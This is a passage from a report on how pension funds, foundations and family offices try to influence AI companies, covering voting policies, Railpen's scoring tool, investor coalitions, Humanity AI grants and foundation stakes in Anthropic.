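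Railpen requires serious harm to someone before it considers voting against a director, but not necessarily a loss to shareholders. In its 2025 policy, Railpen said it "will consider" voting against the responsible director where a company fell short of its expectations and there was evidence of "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance. In its *Global Voting Policy 2026* (2025), Railpen says it "may consider" such a vote, and the test is now "egregious impact", which still covers harm to the public. The examples of risk have changed more. The 2025 list included discrimination, misinformation and job losses. The new list begins with copyright infringement, lawsuits over harmful content and liability for poorly supervised AI decisions, all of which can cost the company itself money. Its examples of systemic risk are now cyberattacks and the depletion of natural resources.

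The new policy also has a large gap, because its rule on directors covers only companies outside the United States and so does not apply to Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Nvidia. Railpen can still talk to these companies and vote for shareholder proposals about their AI, including those on jobs, human rights and misinformation. Railpen links its caution to American securities law, which places extra duties on large shareholders who appear to be trying to influence control of a company.

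Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, published its view of responsible AI in 2023. It holds the whole board accountable for AI and expects companies to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems. It also wants independent checks and regular audits, which is more than the American funds ask for. Majority Action classifies the document as a statement of expectations, separate from voting policy. The document doesn't name any event that would lead to a vote against a director.

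| Fund | What has to happen before a possible vote against a director | Must someone have suffered harm? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Weak AI oversight materially harms shareholders, and the fund finds the board's oversight, response or disclosure inadequate | Yes, shareholders |
| Vermont | Weak AI oversight or management materially affects shareholders | Yes, shareholders |
| Florida | The board fails to set risk guidelines, review management's proposals and build expertise | No |
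| CalPERS | There is evidence of failed or insufficient oversight of AI-related risks | No |
| Railpen | A company outside the United States falls short of expectations and its AI has an "egregious impact" | Yes, but not necessarily shareholders |
| Norges Bank Investment Management | No stated trigger | Not applicable |

If an American company released a powerful model with no director responsible for overseeing AI, CalPERS could withhold its votes at the next annual meeting, but the San Francisco and Vermont funds would wait. If criminals then used the model to shut down hospitals but the company's share price kept rising, those two funds would still have no grounds to act, and Railpen would have grounds only if the company were based outside the United States. Every one of these funds says only that it "may" act, so a company might not lose any votes.

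Majority Action attributes the silence of most American funds to political attacks on environmental and social investing, narrow readings of fiduciary duty and the lack of federal AI law. It expects new state laws in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois to help, because even cautious trustees can consider the money shareholders could lose if a company breaks the law. British funds have more guidance to draw on. Pensions UK, the trade body for workplace schemes, strengthened its voting recommendations on AI and cybersecurity for 2026, according to Mondaq's *Pensions UK updated voting guidelines for 2026*.

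Writing their own voting policy may soon matter more for small funds. Many have relied on a proxy adviser's standard recommendations, but Glass Lewis, one of the two dominant advisers, will stop offering its standard policy after the 2026 season and move clients towards custom ones. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have stopped using proxy advisers and now use internal AI systems instead. Majority Action thinks AI could let a small fund apply its own policy cheaply, but warns that a system trained on past votes and financial measures may handle system-level risk poorly. A small fund that wants its votes to reflect such risk would therefore need to include it in its instructions to the system.

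### Campaigns on jobs and spending

Thomas DiNapoli, New York State's comptroller, is the sole trustee of a $273 billion pension fund, so he can start a campaign without persuading a board. According to *NY Common joins allocator push on company AI transparency* (2026), he has pressed companies that had attributed job cuts to AI, including Amazon, Salesforce, Meta and Pinterest, for more information about the layoffs and future effects on their workers. He argues that investors cannot otherwise tell a thoughtful strategy from short-term cost cutting.

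DiNapoli is asking for information, so a company could comply fully and still cut as many jobs as it had planned. The campaign is also a small part of the fund's work. Three of the 28 shareholder proposals it filed in 2025 were about AI transparency.

CalSTRS has discussed jobs with companies only in private, for example in its talks with 18 companies. It has also raised AI's electricity use with regulators and power companies, because data centre demand was delaying the closure of coal plants and CalSTRS aims for net zero portfolio emissions by 2050. Connecticut's funds want to know how companies use AI in different parts of their business and how each use affects jobs. This is slow work, but a fund can hardly propose a sensible remedy before it knows which jobs are at risk.

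In Canada, SHARE holds such talks for the investors it works with, so a small fund doesn't need to hire its own AI specialist. SHARE's requests are more specific than CalSTRS's. It pressed the software companies Open Text and Kinaxis to cover AI in their human rights policies, and Open Text and Lightspeed to write oversight of AI risks into their board committees' charters. All three companies agreed. Makinde and Lee also suggest that investors ask about audits, the choice of AI suppliers, ways for outsiders to report harm, and lobbying on AI rules. Lobbying is easy to overlook, but a company with an excellent AI policy can still pay to defeat a safety law.

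The most recent campaign is about whether spending on AI will pay off. SOC Investment Group, which works with pension funds sponsored by American unions, lists proposals on its *Artificial Intelligence* page dated 30 November 2026 for the 2027 annual meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. It says these companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres without disclosing how much revenue their AI products earn, or how much they would need to earn for a competitive return. It wants each company to publish a report with both figures.

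These figures would help a trustee worried about an AI bubble. Their effect on safety is harder to predict, since a company with a public revenue target might build fewer data centres, or it might rush out products to meet the target.

SOC Investment Group has also targeted the frontier labs' share offerings. In October 2026 it urged Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley to postpone Anthropic's offering, and in November it advised pension funds to be cautious about buying the shares. It had given similar advice about SpaceX in June. An index-tracking fund has more freedom at this stage than after the company joins the index, because it can still decline to buy.

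### How Railpen scores a company

Railpen's framework goes into more detail than any of these campaigns. The version published in 2025 begins by sorting companies by how much AI matters to them. AI has low significance for a company that uses ready-made tools for a few supporting tasks, and medium significance for one that adapts such tools for several supporting tasks. It has high significance for a company that develops AI, relies on it in its core business, or uses it where mistakes could endanger people, large payments or protected data.

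Railpen then assesses companies of medium and high significance against eight indicators, grouped under governance, strategy, risk management and performance reporting. All of these companies must meet core expectations, and those of high significance must meet further ones. For example, every company needs a senior person responsible for AI risks, while those of high significance also need board oversight and a director with AI expertise. Railpen reads what each company has published and asks it about the gaps.

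The 2025 version gave investors no scores, so it was hard to compare two companies or track one over time. Railpen's *Navigating AI* (2026), published in September, turns it into a scoring tool. An investor first looks at a company's exposure in three ways:

- whether its failure could spread through the economy, as an outage at a large cloud provider would
- how its sector uses AI, since a bank faces different risks from a retailer
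- which models the company itself relies on, what it uses them for and whether they have caused incidents

The investor can also look for risks shared across the portfolio, such as many companies depending on the same AI supplier. This would not show up in an assessment of any one company.

The investor then answers 18 questions about the company, 15 of which are scored. Fourteen are worth up to 5 points each, and one, on whether the company publishes a comprehensive AI policy, is worth up to 10, for a maximum of 80. Companies that score below 25% of the maximum are rated "laggards", followed by "nascent" (25% to 39%), "emerging" (40% to 64%), "established" (65% to 84%) and "best practice" (above 85%).

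Railpen has assessed about 30 companies in its actively managed share portfolio, but the sample results it publishes identify them only by labels such as "Company A". Its 2025 report did name companies with good disclosure, including Sony. The table below scores Sony on the 2026 questions, using only Railpen's summary of the AI chapter in Sony's 2024 sustainability report and the passage Railpen quotes. The scores are illustrative and might well be higher if Sony's other publications were included.

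| Part of the tool | Maximum | What Sony reported | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy and strategy | 20 | Ethics guidelines with stated principles, but nothing on AI's place in its strategy | 15 |
| Board oversight | 10 | An AI ethics committee since 2019, but no mention of the board | 0 |
| Day-to-day management | 10 | An AI ethics office and online training for staff | 10 |
| Identifying and managing risks | 10 | Ethics assessments during product development and internal requirements for products | 10 |
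| External engagement | 20 | Work with an outside body, the Partnership on AI, but nothing on audits, user feedback or telling users about AI | 5 |
| Public reporting | 10 | More than 100 ethics assessments completed, but nothing on incidents | 2.5 |
| Total | 80 | | 42.5 |

Sony scores 42.5 out of 80, or 53%, which rates as "emerging". Good answers to the two questions on the board would add 10 points and lift it to 66%, or "established". If its board already oversees AI, Sony could gain those points just by writing two paragraphs about it.

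The tool measures what companies disclose, as Railpen acknowledges. A company could score 70 out of 80 and be rated "best practice" without auditing its approach to AI or disclosing whether it has had any incidents. Railpen warns investors not to treat a policy as proof of good risk management. About half of the companies it assessed had a policy that mentioned principles for responsible AI, and most of those policies only listed the principles.

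The score is therefore most useful for preparing for a meeting with the company. Railpen suggests asking how the company chose its AI supplier, what controls it has for its main risks, and why it has not prioritised a risk that its competitors have prioritised. Railpen gives priority to companies where the financial exposure is large, a failure could spread widely and a change of practice would influence others. Its *Responsible Technology Engagement Plan 2026* covers the years to 2030.

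Railpen also wants other investors to use the tool, so that companies hear the same expectations from many shareholders. Railpen does not name any other fund that has adopted it.

### The coalitions

The largest joint effort is the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their contribution to social and environmental goals, launched it in September 2022. The launch statement, AIwire's *The World Benchmarking Alliance Announces Coalition to Address AI Ethical Risks* (2022), gives 39 supporting members, though the Alliance's later counts of the founding group are slightly higher. According to the Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), the coalition had 78 members by November 2025, made up of 64 investors with $11.3 trillion under management and 14 civil society groups.

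Four asset managers lead the coalition: Amundi, Boston Common, Candriam and Fidelity International. Majority Action describes the membership as mainly European managers. Since 2024 the coalition has asked technology companies for four things:

- ethical principles for the AI they develop, use or buy
- strong governance and oversight of AI
- evidence of how they put the principles into practice, down to particular products
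- assessments of AI's impact, especially on human rights and in high-risk uses

The coalition combines a public ranking with private talks. The Alliance's benchmark shows which technology companies disclose too little about AI, and investors then contact those companies individually and together. The 2025 progress report describes how responsive individual companies were, so companies that ignore the coalition risk some embarrassment. World Benchmarking Alliance's *All you need to know about the Collective Impact Coalition* calls the effort a "coordinated engagement campaign", which requires closer coordination than a joint letter but much less than a promise to vote together.

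The $11.3 trillion is the money that the coalition's members manage, and much of it belongs to their clients. The total may include a pension fund's savings because its manager joined, even if the fund's trustees have never heard of the coalition.

Railpen takes part in two other groups. In 2019 it joined the Cybersecurity Coalition, led by Royal London Asset Management, which planned to focus in 2025 and 2026 on the overlap between AI and cybersecurity. The second group, the Big Tech and Human Rights initiative, started in March 2023 and discusses AI governance with large technology companies.

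Several other bodies help investors learn without organising joint demands. Asset owners have the most influence at the PRI, where they elect most of the board, although asset managers are also members. So far, the PRI has mainly played a supporting role on AI. It gave the Collective Impact Coalition an award for the coalition's work on human rights (PRI, 2025). Its *Resolution Database* also lets investors look up shareholder proposals, including one on AI agents at the credit-reporting company Equifax, which the filer later withdrew.

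BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on sustainability, runs a working group for asset managers, private capital investors and investment banks, but does not list pension funds among the intended participants. According to BSR's *Investor Working Group on Responsible AI*, the group meets online every two months for a year, and members pay to take part. They can use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. After each meeting, they receive a short summary of risks and possible questions, and each member decides how to use it.

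The Thomson Reuters Foundation runs the AI Company Data Initiative, which supplies information that any of these investors can use. The initiative is based on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. According to Thomson Reuters, companies can fill in a free survey about where they use AI and compare themselves with others in their sector. The foundation also collects information that companies have published. In May 2026 the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, a network of investors, held a session on using the results, according to its *Investor Webinar* page. One of the speakers came from Castlefield, a British asset manager that uses the data.

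Pension funds have begun to use the data too. Northern LGPS, a partnership of local government pension funds in the north of England, cites the initiative when discussing AI governance in its *Quarterly Stewardship Report* (2026). For a fund with a small stewardship team, looking up a company in an existing dataset takes far less work than researching it from scratch.

| Body | Who leads it | How far coordination goes |
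|---|---|---|
| Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI | Asset managers, with a non-profit as convener | Shared requests and joint talks with companies |
| Cybersecurity Coalition | An asset manager | Joint talks with companies |
| PRI | A board on which asset owners elect most members | On AI, shared information on shareholder proposals |
| BSR working group | A non-profit | Private discussion and learning |
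| Investor Alliance for Human Rights | A non-profit network of investors | Training on AI data, to support joint talks |
| AI Company Data Initiative | A corporate foundation, with UNESCO | Shared data |

Asset managers lead most of the bodies that make joint requests to companies about AI, and the body that asset owners control most does the least direct bargaining. Managers have more staff for this work and already meet the companies, but competition on returns may make them cautious. Trustees who want a tougher approach can keep control of the votes, as Railpen usually does for shares that outside managers hold for it.

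### Catastrophic risk

Neither the funds' voting rules nor the coalitions' requests mention engineered pandemics or loss of control over advanced AI. Makinde and Lee reviewed about 55 North American shareholder proposals. Human rights was the most common subject, with 14 proposals, and the other main themes were misinformation, general disclosure and the environment.

Norges Bank Investment Management comes closest to asking companies whether they can contain their strongest AI models. It expects them to place additional controls on AI systems that could pose particularly severe risks to people or society, to ensure effective human oversight, and to explain how their systems "align with human values and intent". It could put that question to Alphabet without changing its written expectations.

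Railpen cites Microsoft's safety framework for frontier models as an example of good practice, and it points investors to benchmarks that test how readily models give out harmful information. But its scoring tool has no question about tests for dangerous capabilities. The systemic risk Railpen lists for frontier developers is that many companies using the same model could make the same mistake.

In a footnote to its voting policy, Railpen recommends a White House document from July 2023 as a "sensible baseline" for companies. In that document, leading AI developers promised to test their models for biological and cyber dangers before release. A company that broke this promise would fall short of Railpen's stated expectations. However, the seven developers that first made the promise were all American, so Railpen's rule on voting against directors would not apply to them.

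SOC Investment Group notes that the frontier labs acknowledge "perhaps existential" risks to society, but its campaigns concentrate on investment returns, accounting and corporate governance. Better governance could also help with safety, since a board that answers to shareholders is easier to question about a dangerous model, but the group has not made safety the purpose of its proposals.

According to Majority Action, the asset manager Federated Hermes instead concentrates on companies that build AI into business software, because these companies shape how people use AI and smaller companies give investors better access to management. This makes sense for bias or job losses, which depend a good deal on how a product works. It does little about catastrophic risk, because a software company that rents a model from a frontier lab has no say over how the lab trains or secures the model.

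Under their voting rules, San Francisco, Vermont and Railpen act only after harm has occurred, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe. CalPERS and Florida can act earlier. CalPERS, for example, could interpret "AI-related risks" to include loss of control and withhold its vote from a director whose company could not explain who has the authority to stop the release of a dangerous model.

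## How do foundations use grants and endowments to influence AI?

Foundations can pay for work on AI that pension trustees would struggle to justify to their members, such as tests for dangerous capabilities or campaigns for stricter laws. Foundations also have endowments, which may hold shares in the companies their grantees criticise.

The Ford Foundation had investments worth $17.16 billion at the end of 2025, up from $16.40 billion a year earlier, according to Ford Foundation's *2025 Audited Financial Statements and Footnotes* (2026). The legal minimum of 5% would come to about $858 million a year, and more than $16 billion would stay invested. Ford has also reserved $1 billion for "mission investments", which are supposed to do some good as well as earn a return, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. (ImpactAlpha is a news site about this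 kind of investing, and Ford is one of its investors.)

Few foundations have anything like Ford's resources. Cambridge Associates' *Foundation Annual Flash Statistics Report* (2026) covers 115 foundations with $255 billion between them, and the median one has $422 million. If it spends 5% of that a year, it has about $21 million for all its causes. It could hardly run a serious AI programme alone, so it has good reason to pool money with others.

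In most foundations, programme staff choose the grants, while an investment team or outside managers manage the endowment. A foundation can therefore fund a critic of an AI company and own part of that company without anyone having decided to do both.

### Humanity AI

Ten American foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. They are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. The initiative's five priorities are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. It aims to make sure people "have a stake in the future of artificial intelligence", according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

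Members must make grants in at least one of the five areas, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). If the ten members split the $500 million evenly, each would spend $10 million a year. For Ford, that is a little over 1% of the minimum the law requires it to spend each year.

Members of Humanity AI can contribute to its $500 million commitment in two ways. They can make "aligned" grants, choosing the recipients and paying them directly but counting the money towards the total. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* announced a set of these grants. Members can also pay into a pooled fund, which the non-profit Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

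Aligned grants are quicker to make than pooled ones, because ten boards don't have to agree on them. But outsiders can't easily tell how much of the money is new. A foundation that had already planned to support a journalism project on AI could relabel that grant as aligned without spending any more. Money in the pooled fund is better evidence of joint action, because the foundation has given up some control over it.

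The pooled fund is still small. Its first awards, in May 2026, came to $8 million for 12 organisations. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies; the Pulitzer Center, which trains journalists; and TechEquity, which campaigns on the industry's economic effects. The other $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society that will begin with public meetings in libraries. The total in Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* also includes $10 million for an open call that had not yet begun.

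Those awards are 1.6% of the $500 million, or 3.6% with the open call. Europe has a similar pool but no large announced total. Eighteen funders have pledged €10 million to it, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Counting only the money that foundations allocate together, the American and European efforts are about the same size so far.

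Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), which opened in September, offers American non-profits between $75,000 and $1 million for projects led by the people whom AI affects, such as workers, teachers or artists. It covers only education, labour and culture, leaving out democracy and security, and excludes research-only projects. Where a project uses AI models, the call favours open ones that anyone can download and run. These suit a union or school that wants control of its own system, but nobody can recall such a model if it later proves dangerous.

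Humanity AI has probably done the most to bring in foundations new to the subject. Its co-chair, Michele Jawando, recruited several funders that had done little on AI, including Doris Duke and Lumina, according to Associated Press' *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder’s philanthropy* (2026). When it launched, Humanity AI invited others to join, but in September 2026 it still described itself as led by ten philanthropies.

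None of the first 12 grantees' project descriptions mentions engineered pandemics or loss of control over an AI system. A grant to the Council on Foreign Relations for "consequential AI issues" might cover these risks. The rest of the money is for rights, jobs, schools, journalism and public debate.

### Who pays for work on catastrophic risk?

The AI Safety Fund pays independent researchers to work out how to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, announced the fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. The money came from those companies and from philanthropists: the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

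Labs have reason to contribute because they need such tests themselves and can share the results. But their contributions make researchers partly dependent on the companies whose models they examine. Philanthropic money reduces that dependence but doesn't end it. Packard supports both this fund and Humanity AI, so one foundation can pay for both kinds of work.

The Hewlett Foundation, which is not among Humanity AI's founders, has promised $100 million over five years to address security risks from AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It wants to protect power grids, water systems and hospitals from AI-enabled attacks, and to reduce dangers from biotechnology "while safeguards remain feasible" (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). It had already made $10 million of exploratory grants and planned another $10 million by the end of 2026. The programme is ten times the size of the AI Safety Fund's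 initial budget, although only part of it concerns AI and only part concerns catastrophe.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition, launched in 2026, brings together more than 50 organisations from technology, philanthropy, research and campaigning. Its steering committee includes Omidyar Network and the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for its 2023 open letter asking labs to pause the training of their most powerful models. The coalition divides its work into policy, the design of safer AI systems, cooperation among countries other than the United States and China, public messaging, and markets. The markets work aims to create demand and incentives for better AI, which could eventually give investors a role.

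| Initiative | Who takes part | Money | Main AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI | Ten American foundations | $500 million promised over five years; $8 million in first pooled grants | Jobs, democracy, education, culture, security |
| European AI & Society Fund | 18 funders | €10 million | Human rights, democracy, social justice |
| AI Safety Fund | AI companies, foundations and individual donors | Over $10 million at launch | Dangerous capabilities of the most advanced models |
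| Hewlett's security initiative | One foundation | $100 million over five years | Attacks on infrastructure, biotechnology |
| Pro-Human AI Coalition | More than 50 organisations | No published budget | Safety, concentration of power, fairness |

The biggest private funders of work on catastrophic risk act largely outside these groups. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, have given away more than $4 billion, most of it through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Global health has received the largest share, but the couple have funded AI safety for about a decade and pay for research, policy work and lobbying, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. They gave over $600 million in the 2025 financial year, six times what Humanity AI's ten members would spend together in an average year.

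### Paying for investors to cooperate

Foundations can also fund resources that other investors share, as the Thomson Reuters Foundation does with its AI Company Data Initiative. In 2023, Ford and the venture capital firm General Catalyst supported a "manifesto for responsible AI", according to ImpactAlpha.

There is a good economic argument for such grants. If a foundation covered the $5 million cost of the joint effort in the earlier example of fifty pension funds, no fund would save money by leaving. That is nearly a quarter of the median foundation's yearly spending, but about 0.6% of Ford's. The foundation would still have to persuade the pension funds' trustees that its aims were compatible with theirs.

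Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, has recruited other foundations as fellow investors. It makes both grants and for-profit investments, and had put together a $30 million portfolio on generative AI by March 2026, Associated Press reported. It also backed an institute at the union federation AFL-CIO that made an agreement with Microsoft about the use of AI at work. It mostly offers other foundations contacts and investments they can join, as it did with Anthropic.

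### How three foundations bought into Anthropic

In late 2023, Mike Kubzansky, then chief executive of Omidyar Network, heard that Anthropic was raising money and asked whether it would like an investor who cared about its mission. He was too late for that round, but Anthropic soon told him about another chance to invest. The administrators of FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, were selling its nearly 30 million Anthropic shares to repay creditors.

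Kubzansky called Darren Walker, then president of Ford, and nearly a dozen other foundation heads. Two of them agreed to join him. In early 2024, Ford invested $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million, buying just under 250,000 shares in total at about $30 each. Omidyar Network confirmed the purchase and said it bought just under 50,000 of the shares.

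Ford did buy Anthropic shares from the FTX estate, as reported, but they amounted to only about 0.03% of its endowment. The three foundations together accounted for less than 1% of the $884 million sale.

ImpactAlpha reported that several other foundations were interested but could not get approval before the auction closed. A couple withdrew because their staff doubted that the purchase would do any good and asked why Anthropic would need their money when it already had so much. The $7.5 million went to FTX's estate, not to Anthropic.

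By June 2026 the shares had risen more than thirtyfold, according to ImpactAlpha's *SpaceX, Anthropic IPOs set to unlock billions in liquidity for impact LPs*. That would make the combined stake worth at least $225 million, including about $150 million for Ford. Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. None of the three foundations appears to have announced a sale or said the stake had changed anything at the company.

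### What a small stake can do

The foundations hoped their investments would give them influence. *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024), an Observer article written on behalf of Ford and Omidyar Network, argued that an early stake would help put the public interest at the centre of a fast-growing industry. Omidyar Network hoped that mission-minded shareholders would help protect Anthropic's safety priorities, even with a small stake. Rey Ramsey, president of the Nathan Cummings Foundation, also expected to learn a lot from being an owner.

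Their main request was about jobs. Kubzansky wanted workers to have a say when Anthropic's customers introduced AI, and suggested that the company give customers a guide to good practice. He made no specific request about dangerous capabilities, although Anthropic's reputation for safety was part of the attraction.

The foundations could not insist on either. They invested without side letters, which are private agreements that give an investor extra rights, and could only hope for regular conversations. Kubzansky acknowledged this, telling ImpactAlpha that "we're under no illusions". Omidyar Network praised the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board because it shields the company from investor pressure. That includes pressure from a foundation that wants Anthropic to be more careful, as well as from shareholders who want it to cut corners.

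Anthropic's listing left small shareholders with even less power. Its seven co-founders jointly direct a special share with 50.1% of the votes on key matters, including the election of some directors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders would win those votes even if every other shareholder sided with the foundations. Yet they own roughly a tenth of the company, judging by KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, which values their pledge to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion.

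A grant once bought more influence over a lab than these shares did. In 2017 Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave OpenAI's non-profit $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and stayed until 2021. OpenAI was small and needed the money, whereas a foundation could hardly get the same terms from a lab worth over a trillion dollars.

Another practical problem is that few foundations own AI shares they could vote. Ford and Nathan Cummings rarely buy into single companies and normally invest through fund managers. Such a foundation could more realistically tell its managers how to vote on AI, as a pension fund can. This would also cover far more money. AI companies make up about a quarter of the world's listed shares by value, going by the Bank of England's figures. If a third of Ford's endowment were in shares, held in proportion to the world market,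 about $1.4 billion of it would be in AI companies, nearly 300 times what Ford paid for its Anthropic stake.

The return has turned out to be the strongest argument for owning AI shares. ImpactAlpha estimates that the Nathan Cummings Foundation's $1 million investment could bring in at least three times what the foundation gives away in a year. But the foundation can't spend the gain while it holds the shares, so this is an argument for selling them at some point. Nobody could have counted on this result in 2024, and other investments in start-ups by well-meaning investors have become worthless.

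### When the endowment profits from what grantees oppose

Through Humanity AI, the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network help fund the AI Now Institute and TechEquity to hold the AI industry to account. Both funders have also bought shares in an AI company, which may lose value if their grantees win strict laws.

Most foundations would gain or lose little money from an AI company's spending on safety. In the earlier example, safety testing costs an AI company $2 billion and saves others $20 billion. Suppose that the Nathan Cummings Foundation has a $30 million stake in that company, which is worth $1 trillion, and that half of the foundation's $450 million endowment (its size in 2018) is spread across world stock markets worth $100 trillion. The testing would cost the foundation $60,000 through its AI stake and save it $45,000 elsewhere, a net loss of $15,000, which is hardly enough to sway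 anyone. But a law that halved the AI company's value would cost the foundation $15 million, more than it gives away in a year.

The OpenAI Foundation is the extreme case. Most of its roughly $130 billion is a 26% stake in OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. If OpenAI ran the $2 billion of tests, the foundation would bear $520 million of the cost and have almost no other holdings that would benefit from them. But it also appoints OpenAI's board, which gives it a power over safety that no other foundation has over a frontier lab. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of OpenAI's critics, asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

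A foundation can also become an owner of a frontier lab by accident. In 2017 the Surdna Foundation, which supports racial justice, put $5 million into a fund run by the venture capital firm DBL Partners. The fund owned shares in SpaceX, which then planned to provide affordable satellite internet worldwide. In February 2026 Elon Musk merged SpaceX with his AI company xAI. xAI had used gas turbines without permits to power some of its data centres next to low-income and Black communities in the American South. Surdna's Adam Connaker told ImpactAlpha that SpaceX could supply most of the cash the foundation needed for the next 18 months.

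Surdna could not sell in protest because, as a limited partner, it has to wait for the fund to sell. A DBL partner sits on SpaceX's board, so DBL might have to wait up to a year after the listing. Other foundations with money in the funds of DBL or Capricorn, another early SpaceX investor, included California Wellness, McKnight and Marguerite Casey.

Owners of Anthropic shares at least chose them. All three foundations said they would sell if the company failed to live up to its stated values. They also admitted the risk of "impact washing", that their good name might make Anthropic look more responsible than it was. They did not publish a test for when to sell, which makes it easier to put off a sale as the shares rise. Selling would do little financial harm to a company of Anthropic's size, although a public explanation from Ford might embarrass it.

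The stake has also brought Ford political trouble. When Anthropic quarrelled with the Trump administration over the use of its models, the conservative news site The Daily Wire ran *Liberal Foundation Called Out By JD Vance Has Stake In AI Company*, which used the shares to link Anthropic to the foundation's politics. Having a friendly shareholder like Ford may hurt Anthropic too.

Tuna and Moskovitz have tried to keep their investments from influencing their grantmaking. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and by November 2025 the stake was worth an estimated $500 million. Early in 2025 the couple moved it into a non-profit vehicle so that any large gain would go to charity and nobody could suspect them of funding AI policy work to enrich themselves, according to Forbes India. This deals well with personal gain but leaves their grantees in an awkward position, because a higher Anthropic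 share price still means more money for grants, including grants to people who think Anthropic should slow down.

Many more charities may soon be in that position. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to KSL. At the listing valuation, those shares would be worth $75 billion, over four times Ford's endowment, and the co-founders' pledge would add $112 billion. Employees also have shares to give away, though many cannot sell or donate most of them until spring 2027. A research group that hopes for some of this money may hesitate to publish a harsh report on Anthropic, even if no donor asks it to hold back. Foundations whose wealth comes from cars or online auctions could usefully pay for that report instead, provided their endowments don't depend too heavily on AI shares. Charity law in the United States and Britain gives their trustees some room to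 consider such conflicts when they invest.

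## What influence do family offices and fund investors have over private AI labs?

There is very little evidence that wealthy families have organised on AI risk, and the leading labs have adopted rules that leave most investors with no say in how they develop AI. Families should be the easiest asset owners to organise, because they can invest in a lab without asking a regulator or a board of trustees, and can then complain directly to the founders about safety testing.

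### What family offices report about AI

UBS surveyed 307 family offices for its 2026 report, and 65% had money in AI, far more than in any other theme. About half of these AI investors held data-centre investments, and similar shares held AI software companies and chipmakers. The head of one Hong Kong office attributed the enthusiasm to fear of missing out.

UBS doesn't break these investments down by route, but its figures for whole portfolios give a rough idea of how families invest. An average family office with $1 billion to invest would have about $320 million in public shares, $90 million in private equity funds and $80 million in private companies it chose itself. Most families therefore probably own AI much as pension funds do, through public shares in companies such as Nvidia. J.P. Morgan Private Bank (2026) found that 65% of the 333 offices it surveyed planned to prioritize AI,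 yet many had nothing in venture capital or growth equity, the usual ways to invest in a lab before it lists its shares.

Family offices in the Asia-Pacific region are the most likely to invest directly in companies. There, 79% do so, and 80% name AI as a main sector for direct investment, according to Citi Wealth's *Asia-Pacific family offices outpace global peers as 26 percent exceed returns* (2026). These investments could include a stake in a frontier lab, but they could equally be in a local company that makes warehouse software.

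UBS asked families which of 16 named risks worried them, and harm to society from AI was not on the list. The closest options were cyberattacks, which 43% feared over the next five years, and new technology disrupting the family's own business or investments, at 33%. Citi Wealth (2026) surveyed more than 350 offices in June and July and found that inflation was the top concern, followed by interest rates, the stability of the financial system and market volatility.

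The UBS survey did not list human extinction as an option, so a family worried about it would have had to tick "other", which 3% of respondents did. Banks run these surveys partly to learn what advice their clients might pay for, so the omission may reflect the banks' interests more than the families'.

Families worry about using AI. *AI in the Family Office*, a Citi report by Krause, Miller and colleagues (2026), drew on interviews with family principals and investment chiefs in North America, Europe, Asia and Latin America. Their main concern was data privacy. In an earlier Citi survey, only 22% of offices had automated any operational tasks with AI. The report also suggests that families check how chatbots describe their charitable work. Families have these concerns as customers, so they would question a software supplier long before they questioned an AI lab about engineered viruses.

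### Would anyone know if families acted together?

Some family money already funds joint work on AI through foundations, including several of those behind Humanity AI. No group of family offices appears to have announced a joint campaign on AI risk, whether about jobs or catastrophe.

Two family offices could agree to press OpenAI about a dangerous model without having to tell anyone. An American single-family office doesn't have to register as an investment adviser. If it holds more than $100 million of US-listed shares, it must publish a list of them every quarter, but the list leaves out stakes in private companies. A lack of public statements is therefore weaker evidence that family offices aren't acting together than it is for pension funds, many of which publish their voting policies.

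Still, the likelier explanation is that family offices have little influence. In the earlier survey that Krause and colleagues cite, 57% of family offices named a lack of in-house expertise as a barrier to adopting technology. An office without the expertise to choose reporting software is poorly placed to judge a lab's tests for dangerous capabilities. Secrecy also limits a family's influence, because a family that complains in private can't attract other investors to its cause.

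### Which labs are still private?

Access to shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI has mostly changed since the start of 2026, when families and venture funds could own part of these labs but ordinary savers could not buy shares in any of them on a stock exchange.

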